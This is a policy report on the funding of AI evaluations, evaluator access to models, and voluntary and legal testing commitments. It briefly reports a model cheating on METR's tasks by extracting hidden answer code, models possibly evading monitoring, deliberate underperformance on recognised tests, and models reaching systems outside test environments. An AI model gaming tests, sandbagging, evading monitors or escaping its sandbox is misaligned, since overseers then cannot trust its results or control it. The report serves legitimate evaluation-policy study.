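# Who pays for AI evaluation and who grants access: public funding, research grants and voluntary company commitments

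## What an evaluation needs and who can supply it

An AI evaluation is a structured test or investigation of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Simple evaluations use a few thousand multiple-choice questions and a program that marks the answers. Others give a model software tasks that would take a skilled person days, or ask security experts to try to get around its safeguards with prompts. Companies cite the results when they release a model, and governments and buyers read them because they have few other ways to judge a system they didn't build. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem using the economic term "credence good", which means a product whose quality the buyer can't readily check, even after buying it.

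Developers, the companies that train and control AI models, test their own models. Third-party evaluators, whom some sources call assessors, are people and organizations outside the developer who test its models or examine its practices. Much of the argument over AI evaluation concerns these evaluators, including who should pay them and who decides what they get to see.

### Developing, running and interpreting a test

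Evaluation involves three jobs that different people can do. Someone has to develop the test by deciding what to measure, writing the tasks and setting the scoring rules. Someone has to run it on a particular model. And someone has to interpret the result, because nobody can tell from a score of 62% alone whether a model is safe to release.

Official guidance divides the work in a similar way. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates choosing objectives and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from running the benchmarks and from analysing and reporting the results. NIST then covered the statistics of benchmark results in a separate report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language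 Models* (2026), from the public institutes (government bodies that evaluate AI models) of nine countries and the European Union, is a guide for third-party evaluators on selecting and running existing tests. It does not cover building tests or interpreting results.

Some of these jobs carry more power than others. In a joint exercise of that network in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no record of Kenya running a model, though they add that this doesn't settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. They also reviewed twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power, data, funding and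 model access behind it were at most partially independent. This result follows partly from their definition, which makes the ability to run and repeat tests a condition of independence. It is still useful to distinguish designing a test from controlling the resources to run it, because an evaluator who writes every question may still need someone else's permission to use them.

### One evaluation from question to report

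In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, published its findings on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. One question was whether the model could fully automate AI research, or reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI's safety framework labels Critical. METR already had a test, a suite of software tasks that yields a "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. METR needed five things to get from this test to a published report.

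An evaluation needs money. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model), which cost money. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. METR is unusual in refusing fees. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), organisations that do this work generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers.

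The evaluation also needed skilled people, more to interpret the results than to run the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, so wide that the estimate is barely informative. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

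Evaluators also need access to the model. The minimum is black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), a "railfree" version, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. These are steps towards deep access, which can extend to a model's internals, its training records, versions without safeguards, or the developer's staff. METR acknowledged that it still couldn't rule out that models were simply getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

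METR also had to know which version of the model it was testing. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, or saved state, of the model. Evaluators sometimes test earlier checkpoints, and those scores may not hold for the product people end up using. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside evaluators early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

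Finally, an evaluator needs the right to publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the report as robust formal oversight.

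### Who holds the inputs

| Input | Who can supply it | Who can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Governments, foundations, developers, other clients of commercial evaluators | Each funder, for its own share |
| Skilled people | Developers, public institutes, universities, non-profit and commercial evaluators | Whoever employs them |
| Access | The developer; for models anyone can download, nobody's help is necessary | The developer, unless a law compels it |
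| A known model version | The developer; evaluators themselves where they hold a copy of the model | The developer |
| The right to publish | The evaluator, until it signs the right away | The developer or any other funder, by contract |

Governments and foundations can fund evaluations, but they don't own the models. Universities and non-profit evaluators have the expertise and usually want to publish, but they have few people. An interviewee in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) attributed the lack of social-impact testing partly to a shortage of research staff. Commercial evaluators may be able to hire faster. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture set up a full-service evaluation practice together in the autumn of 2026. Dave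 and colleagues note the conflict of interest when the company under test pays a commercial evaluator's fees.

Only the developer has some control over all five. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that because evaluation takes privileged information and a lot of money, the leading developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, and what the public learns.

### Why evaluations go unfunded

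Suppose a test of whether models help with a certain kind of cyberattack would cost $2 million to develop and run. (The figures are invented.) Ten parties (some banks, a few government departments, an insurer and the developers themselves) would each find the result worth $0.5 million. Together they would gain $5 million from a $2 million outlay, so the test ought to exist. But no single party will pay $2 million for a result worth $0.5 million to it.

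The ten could split the bill at $0.2 million each, and each would come out $0.3 million ahead. But the published result is just as useful to a party that paid nothing. If one drops out, the other nine pay about $0.22 million each and still gain, while the dropout gets the full $0.5 million benefit for free. Each of the ten can see this, so each has a reason to drop out. Once four are left, they would only break even, and the test doesn't happen.

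Economists call such a thing a public good: one party's use leaves no less for the others, and nobody can easily shut out those who didn't pay. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, work out the general case for benchmarks. Let V(B) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity B, I the investment in it, and C(I) the cost. Society does best by investing until the last dollar's worth of benefit equals its cost:

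V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it stops where

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

For any one of the ten parties above, α is 0.1. Since α is less than 1 and each further dollar buys less than the one before, the private producer stops spending too early. This follows almost directly from the assumption that producers can't capture all the value, and it gives no estimate of the shortfall's size in practice.

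Esposito and Zhang add a reason to expect costs to rise. Once every leading model answers a question correctly, it no longer distinguishes between them. Useful questions therefore have to be near the limit of what the models can do, and fewer and fewer experts can write those. Esposito and Zhang model the cost of replacing outdated questions as rising faster than AI models improve, which is also an assumption about the market for experts, though a plausible one.

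If one party values the test at more than $2 million, that party pays for it alone and the others get the result free, but the test is built to suit the party that pays.

### Why the developer's control of access matters

An AI evaluation needs both money and access to the system being tested, which the developer has to grant. Ten parties who raise $2 million for an evaluation may still have nothing to test if the developer refuses. This differs from an ordinary public good such as a lighthouse, which ten shipowners can build once they have raised the money.

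The developer also has a stake in the result. In the earlier example, suppose that publication would cost the developer a net $1 million in lost sales, while the other nine would gain $4.5 million. After subtracting the developer's loss and the $2 million cost of the test, the overall gain is still $1.5 million, but the developer does better by refusing. A government grant would cover the whole cost of the test but would not change the developer's decision to refuse.

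Lack of access is an old complaint in the field. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that when the US telecommunications agency asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents named lack of access to the components of AI systems, including documentation, data, code and the models themselves, as one of the chief barriers. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, said in January 2026 that no one forces companies to work with outside experts (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Illinois has since passed a law that will require annual third-party audits of large developers from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

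Developers can block evaluation of some models more easily than others. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. When anyone can download a model or buy ordinary use of it, black-box evaluation is close to a normal public good, and funding can achieve a lot. To examine unreleased models, training records and a company's internal incidents, evaluators need the developer's consent or a law that requires access.

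### What counts as a high-quality evaluation

The test has to measure what it is meant to measure, which specialists call construct validity. METR's three time horizons show how easily a test can fail to do this. A score that includes stolen answers measures skill at finding answers, which may be worth knowing but isn't skill at software. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists other problems. A model may refuse a task it could have done, may have seen the questions in training, or may underperform on purpose when it recognises a test.

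Others also have to be able to repeat the evaluation and get a similar result, which depends on details that readers seldom see. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, so two teams with the same model and tasks could honestly publish quite different scores. In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact code and every setting. Publishing the questions makes an evaluation easier to repeat but can make it less valid, because the next model will probably have trained on them.

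Adan and colleagues define independence as evaluators' ability to use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and to report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. By that definition, a government grant with conditions attached can also compromise an evaluator's independence.

Timeliness is harder to define. A result should arrive before the decision it is meant to inform and while the tested version is still in use, but Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding turnaround times too short for confident findings.

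Finally, someone must be able to act on the result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that testing with the US and UK public institutes led to concrete improvements in the company's systems. This is OpenAI's own account, and it describes the easiest case, because the company that learns of the flaw can also fix it. A regulator or a customer can act only on the results they receive.

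### Four views on dividing the work

People who agree on most of this still disagree about who should supply what. Some start from the funding shortfall and argue that governments should pay, through public institutes and research grants, because the benefits are public.

Another view is that voluntary commitments (public promises that no law obliges companies to make or keep) are the quickest way to good evaluations, because developers know their systems best and can grant access immediately. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a developer's reasons for inviting outside testers, and some companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer.

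A third group would rely on large numbers of independent testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the thousands of people willing to test AI systems without any commercial tie to the companies. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safe harbour for them, a promise that developers won't sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules.

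The remaining view is that goodwill and volunteers are not enough for the most serious risks. Its supporters want governments to license assessors, often called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI systems against stated criteria. Developers would pay into a common fund and an intermediary would pay the assessors from it, so that no developer pays its own assessor.

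## The case for public institutes and research grants

In the invented example of the $2 million cyberattack test, a government could solve the funding problem by taxing all ten parties, paying for the test and publishing the results. A foundation can also pay, because it doesn't need to earn its money back.

Governments already test the safety of other products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the example of cars. Even drivers who have never heard of the US road safety agency benefit when it crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

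Governments also have secret knowledge that other evaluators lack. To judge whether a model's answers would help somebody make a nerve agent, for example, an evaluator has to know at which steps people who try usually fail, and governments keep much of that secret. A university team without security clearance has to test something related, such as general chemistry, and guess at the rest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is better placed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) states that CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across the government may take part.

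Public bodies also don't depend on developers' fees. A commercial evaluator may lose a client by publishing an embarrassing result, but a civil servant's salary stays the same. A public body can also run the same tests on many companies' models. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Public bodies can also keep their test questions out of models' training data. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

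### In-house testing

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. In its research spending plans, DSIT allots the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is equal to half the £240 million planned for those four years, but AFP doesn't give a period for the new money, so the annual increase could be large or small.

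CAISI is much smaller, with a budget of $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British budget. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and since the autumn of 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Despite its size, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Public testing on this scale is cheap for a government. If CAISI had spent its whole budget on those evaluations since its first agreements with developers in August 2024, each would have cost roughly $440,000. The true figure is probably lower, because CAISI also writes guidance and does other research.

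### What UK AISI found out about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test to measure how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer systems (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The simpler kind was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Evaluators ran the harder challenges about five times each, with up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

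A challenge of this sort tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to carry out dozens of linked steps across several machines. So the institute had built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete them. Evaluators gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

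Mythos Preview took over the entire network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The average number of steps is more informative because failed attempts also add to it. The model was still improving when it reached its token limit, and the institute expects that it would do better with a larger budget.

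The model failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes technology for running industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

The institute's test networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and Mythos Preview wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to build networks with active monitoring and response. In the meantime, it advised organisations mostly to install security updates, control who has access and keep proper logs.

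A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the checkpoint took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With samples this small, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

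This example is close to what supporters of public testing promise. A hospital or a small bank could read the result for free and act on it the same day. The institute had also run other companies' models on the same network, so readers could see how far ahead Mythos Preview was. But the example doesn't show that public money was enough, because Anthropic had kept the model from general release and the institute could not have bought access like an ordinary customer.

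### Contracts, grants and donated credits

Public institutes also pay people outside government. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one of the institute's programmes, a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. The fund's subjects include the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems from failure, so only some of the money goes to evaluation.

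In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, made the company Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports. The two would develop tests together, and Scale would run them for any developer that asked. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing facilities and would still fall behind demand.

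The agreement was a "cooperative research and development agreement", a standard form under US law. A federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but it may not pay its partner. The evaluation work therefore required hardly any public money. The terms were generous to developers, who could decide whether to share their results with the government and so could keep a bad score private. Scale also makes most of its money by supplying training data for AI, and in June 2025 Meta, an AI developer, bought 49% of the company. An arrangement like this loses much of the independence that public testing is supposed to provide.

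Scale's partnership with CAISSI did produce a useful benchmark. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale withheld the questions from developers. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

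The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, announced $10.9 million in awards for research on safe AI in 2023, under a programme it ran with the foundation Open Philanthropy. The NSF also leads the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which began in January 2024. Researchers apply to the pilot for computing time, data and the use of models, and companies donate some of these resources. OpenAI, for example, offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society.

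Donated credits add to a public budget and can exceed the public money in it. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, lists £165 million of public money for a new biosecurity programme, plus up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. That programme is meant to detect biological threats, not to evaluate the donors. But if an evaluator relied on credits in the same proportion, the companies it tests could supply more than half of its resources. Credits also cost a developer less than their face value, and the developer can stop giving them.

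The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, buys evaluation work by public tender. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in six lots. Five lots each covered a type of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The sixth was for software to evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A tender suits a body that knows what work it wants, since the winner has to deliver what was specified, while a research grant gives the researcher more choice over the work.

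### What a foundation pays for and why

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, published a detailed call for proposals on capability evaluations. It noted that some experts expect AI agents to outperform human professionals at almost every task before long, while others expect a much more modest effect. People on both sides can still accept an "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises to take some step, such as pausing training, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. These commitments depend on tests that can detect the ability, and Coefficient Giving thought existing tests weren't good enough.

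Coefficient Giving offered money for three kinds of work, including harder benchmarks for AI agents. It wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would itself be strong evidence that the model could cause serious harm. A low score on an easy test can show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but a high score on it is inconclusive. Coefficient Giving therefore asked for tasks that take leading human experts days or longer, and it preferred tasks that are obstacles for real attackers over tests of general skill. A proposal on cyberattack would ideally cover a whole attack and relate the scores to what particular kinds of attacker can do.

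Coefficient Giving also offered to fund the science behind the tests. Evaluators can measure what a model does today but find it hard to predict what it will do with better tools or further training. They also don't know how reliably they can detect a model that underperforms on purpose or because someone trained it to. Research on these questions would improve later evaluations, but no single customer has much reason to pay for it.

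The remaining money was for access, including studies of what evaluators need to see and software that makes tests easier to run. Coefficient Giving expected access to get harder because developers would tighten security as their models became more valuable to thieves.

### Money without access

Developers still control access to their models when public or foundation money pays for the evaluation. A university with a £200,000 grant can hire a researcher and pay for tokens, but it will have the same black-box access as any other paying customer.

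A university can build a test and leave an institute to run it. Open Philanthropy's November 2023 call for proposals funded benchmarks built by outsiders. UK AISI and its US counterpart then used two of them, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for cybersecurity, in their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes could run these foundation-funded benchmarks on unreleased models because they already had agreements with the developers.

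Coefficient Giving also hopes technology can help. In principle, an evaluator could test a model inside a sealed computing environment that hides how the model works from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Other methods would let a developer prove mathematically that it had run a given test on a given model. Coefficient Giving says using such methods on the largest models would need significant breakthroughs. Even if they worked, the developer would still have to agree to take part.

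### Grants are slower than models

Coefficient Giving's process is quick for a funder. It aims to answer a short expression of interest within three weeks and a full proposal within another three. It starts investigating the grant only after that, and then someone has to build the test. The institutes published their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, a year after the call that funded LAB-Bench and Cybench. By then LAB-Bench was already becoming less useful, since the model matched or beat human experts in two of its five categories. Scale AI and CAISI took 20 months from their agreement to their first benchmark.

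The difficulty is worse for the hard tests funders most want. Coefficient Giving named FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, as a good example of a challenging benchmark. Leading models at first scored less than 2% on it, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached 25% when Coefficient Giving wrote its call. In September 2026 QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

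An institute with its own staff and a standing agreement can move much faster than a grant programme. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI tested it that month and had results on a newer checkpoint by mid-May, because it had already built The Last Ones. Grants work better for things that last longer than one generation of models, such as Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, which Coefficient Giving encouraged applicants to build on. The slowness of grants is therefore a reason to spend them on tools, methods and training, and to leave the testing of each new model to permanent staff.

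### Budgets and mandates follow politics

ABC News reports that a new CAISI director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

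Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. CAISI still publishes guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October CAISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. But a hospital can't use general guidance to find out whether a particular model is dangerous. If CAISI tests a model and doesn't publish the result, the public has paid for a test that only the government can use.

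Governments can have better reasons than politics for keeping test results secret. A test that draws on classified knowledge of nerve agents may produce a result that the government shouldn't publish. Using secrets in testing therefore conflicts somewhat with making the results benefit everyone, and an institute has to give up a little of one advantage to get the other. It can reduce the conflict by publishing its conclusion without the test questions.

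Political priorities also affect what an institute tests. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government has planned the institute's budget to 2029/30, which makes it easier to hire people and build tests that take years, although a later government can change the plan.

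Foundations don't answer to voters or ministers, so they can keep paying for work that a government has dropped. But they have their own priorities. Coefficient Giving's benchmark funding was for risks that could cause harm on an enormous scale, so a researcher with a good test for unfair hiring decisions would have needed another funder. Foundations also close programmes. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, an earlier copy of Coefficient Giving's call, carries a notice that applications closed on 14 April 2025 and that later applicants should apply to a general programme on AI governance.

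### Testing by consent

British and American institutes test unreleased models because developers let them. DSIT refers to "access agreements" with the major developers. CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

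NIST has published only an outline of the current terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. Developers "frequently" supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which evaluators need to measure capabilities that safeguards could hide. CAISI and the companies share information, and any improvements a company makes as a result are voluntary. NIST's announcement does not set a minimum testing period, give CAISI the right to publish its findings, or require developers to wait for those findings before releasing a model.

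A later White House plan is even harder to judge. In August 2026 the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). At the time of reporting, it had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

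Voluntary access has worked so far. Five large developers have signed agreements with CAISI, and in return they get benefits including free expert testing and a good relationship with a government that may buy their products or regulate them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to be tactful, and its access is least secure when it expects to find something that would be expensive for the company.

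### The European Commission's power to evaluate

The strongest reply to this objection is that a government can change the law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate such a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the developer has handed over aren't enough to tell. The office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

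The AI Office has to consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model. The Commission can then demand access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

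The developer in the invented example stood to lose a net $1 million from publication. With a possible fine of at least €15 million, refusing would be more expensive, provided that the developer believes the Commission would impose the fine. The Commission might then seldom need to use the power, because developers would have more reason to cooperate with informal requests.

The Commission can use this power only to enforce the Act, so it has no general right to test whatever interests it, and the power doesn't oblige anyone to publish a full report. Access is also likely to be slower than under a standing agreement like UK AISI's, because the Commission must first go through consultation and make a formal request. The Commission needs people who can run a test like The Last Ones and interpret the result, so the AI Office's money for outside contractors matters. The Act applies to models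 that developers put on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it, even if it is the company's most capable model.

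## The case for voluntary company commitments, and how they have been kept

A developer can give an evaluator access to its model as soon as the two agree on terms, without the formal steps the European Commission must follow. Developers can therefore offer access in days, which is a large part of the case for relying on voluntary commitments.

Developers also know how their models behave and how tests go wrong. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, a 2024 call for proposals, warns that even experienced developers make common mistakes. It advises test writers to start with one to five questions, run a model on them and read the transcripts, because a first attempt frequently fails to measure what its author wanted. A usable test typically takes several such rounds. A biologist with an ordinary paid account can do this alone, but only on released models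 and without anyone to explain an odd result. Anthropic offered selected applicants direct contact with its specialists, including its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models.

Voluntary access also helps developers protect secrets. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators often need a version without safeguards, which nobody wants widely circulated. A developer can let a few people test it under contract, on the company's own computers, and cut off access if something leaks.

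Voluntary terms are also easier to change while testing methods are immature. A law requiring every developer to report its FrontierMath score would already be out of date, whereas a company and an evaluator can agree on a new test. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, are mostly critical of voluntary measures but grant that they let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and follow one policy across countries with different laws.

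These are good reasons to think that developers could provide excellent conditions for outside testing, but they don't give a developer an incentive to do so when it expects a bad result. In that case, the argument depends on companies making public promises and caring enough about their reputations to keep them.

### What companies promised the White House in 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

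On outside testing, the companies mainly promised to conduct "internal and external red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company attack a model or try to make it behave harmfully. The tests were to cover risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society. Companies also promised to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses and to publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. They did not promise outside testers any particular amount of time, level of access or freedom to publish.

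The first seven companies also limited their promises to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted models already on sale. If "current" meant the frontier at the time of each release, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the promises never covered. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed this loophole.

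Companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments, and the White House set up no system to check whether they kept them. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the sixteen signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The Seoul commitments therefore had a wider reach than the White House ones. The UK government's *Frontier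 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further organisations that had joined by February 2025.

The signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise is strong as written, although each company sets its own thresholds.

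The wording on outside evaluation was weaker. Companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, which a company could do by saying that no outsiders take part.

Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, though the Seoul commitments carried no penalty for failing to do so. A safety framework is a company policy on severe risks that typically describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for, what safeguards it will add if a model has them, and who makes the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had none ten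 months after the deadline.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign the accord.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outsider should then assess the same controls, and a board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

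According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". Checking controls is different from red-teaming a model, because an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without learning how well the model can plan a cyberattack.

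An audit of controls can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. An auditor who examines a company's controls might notice that a test environment is badly sealed, which a benchmark score would not show.

The accord lets the companies decide what counts as a good audit. It appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but her examples are convincing. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is now judging, or might agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Two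 companies could then keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality, and their customers couldn't tell which review was better.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to, and Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged earlier that month to host embedded evaluators.

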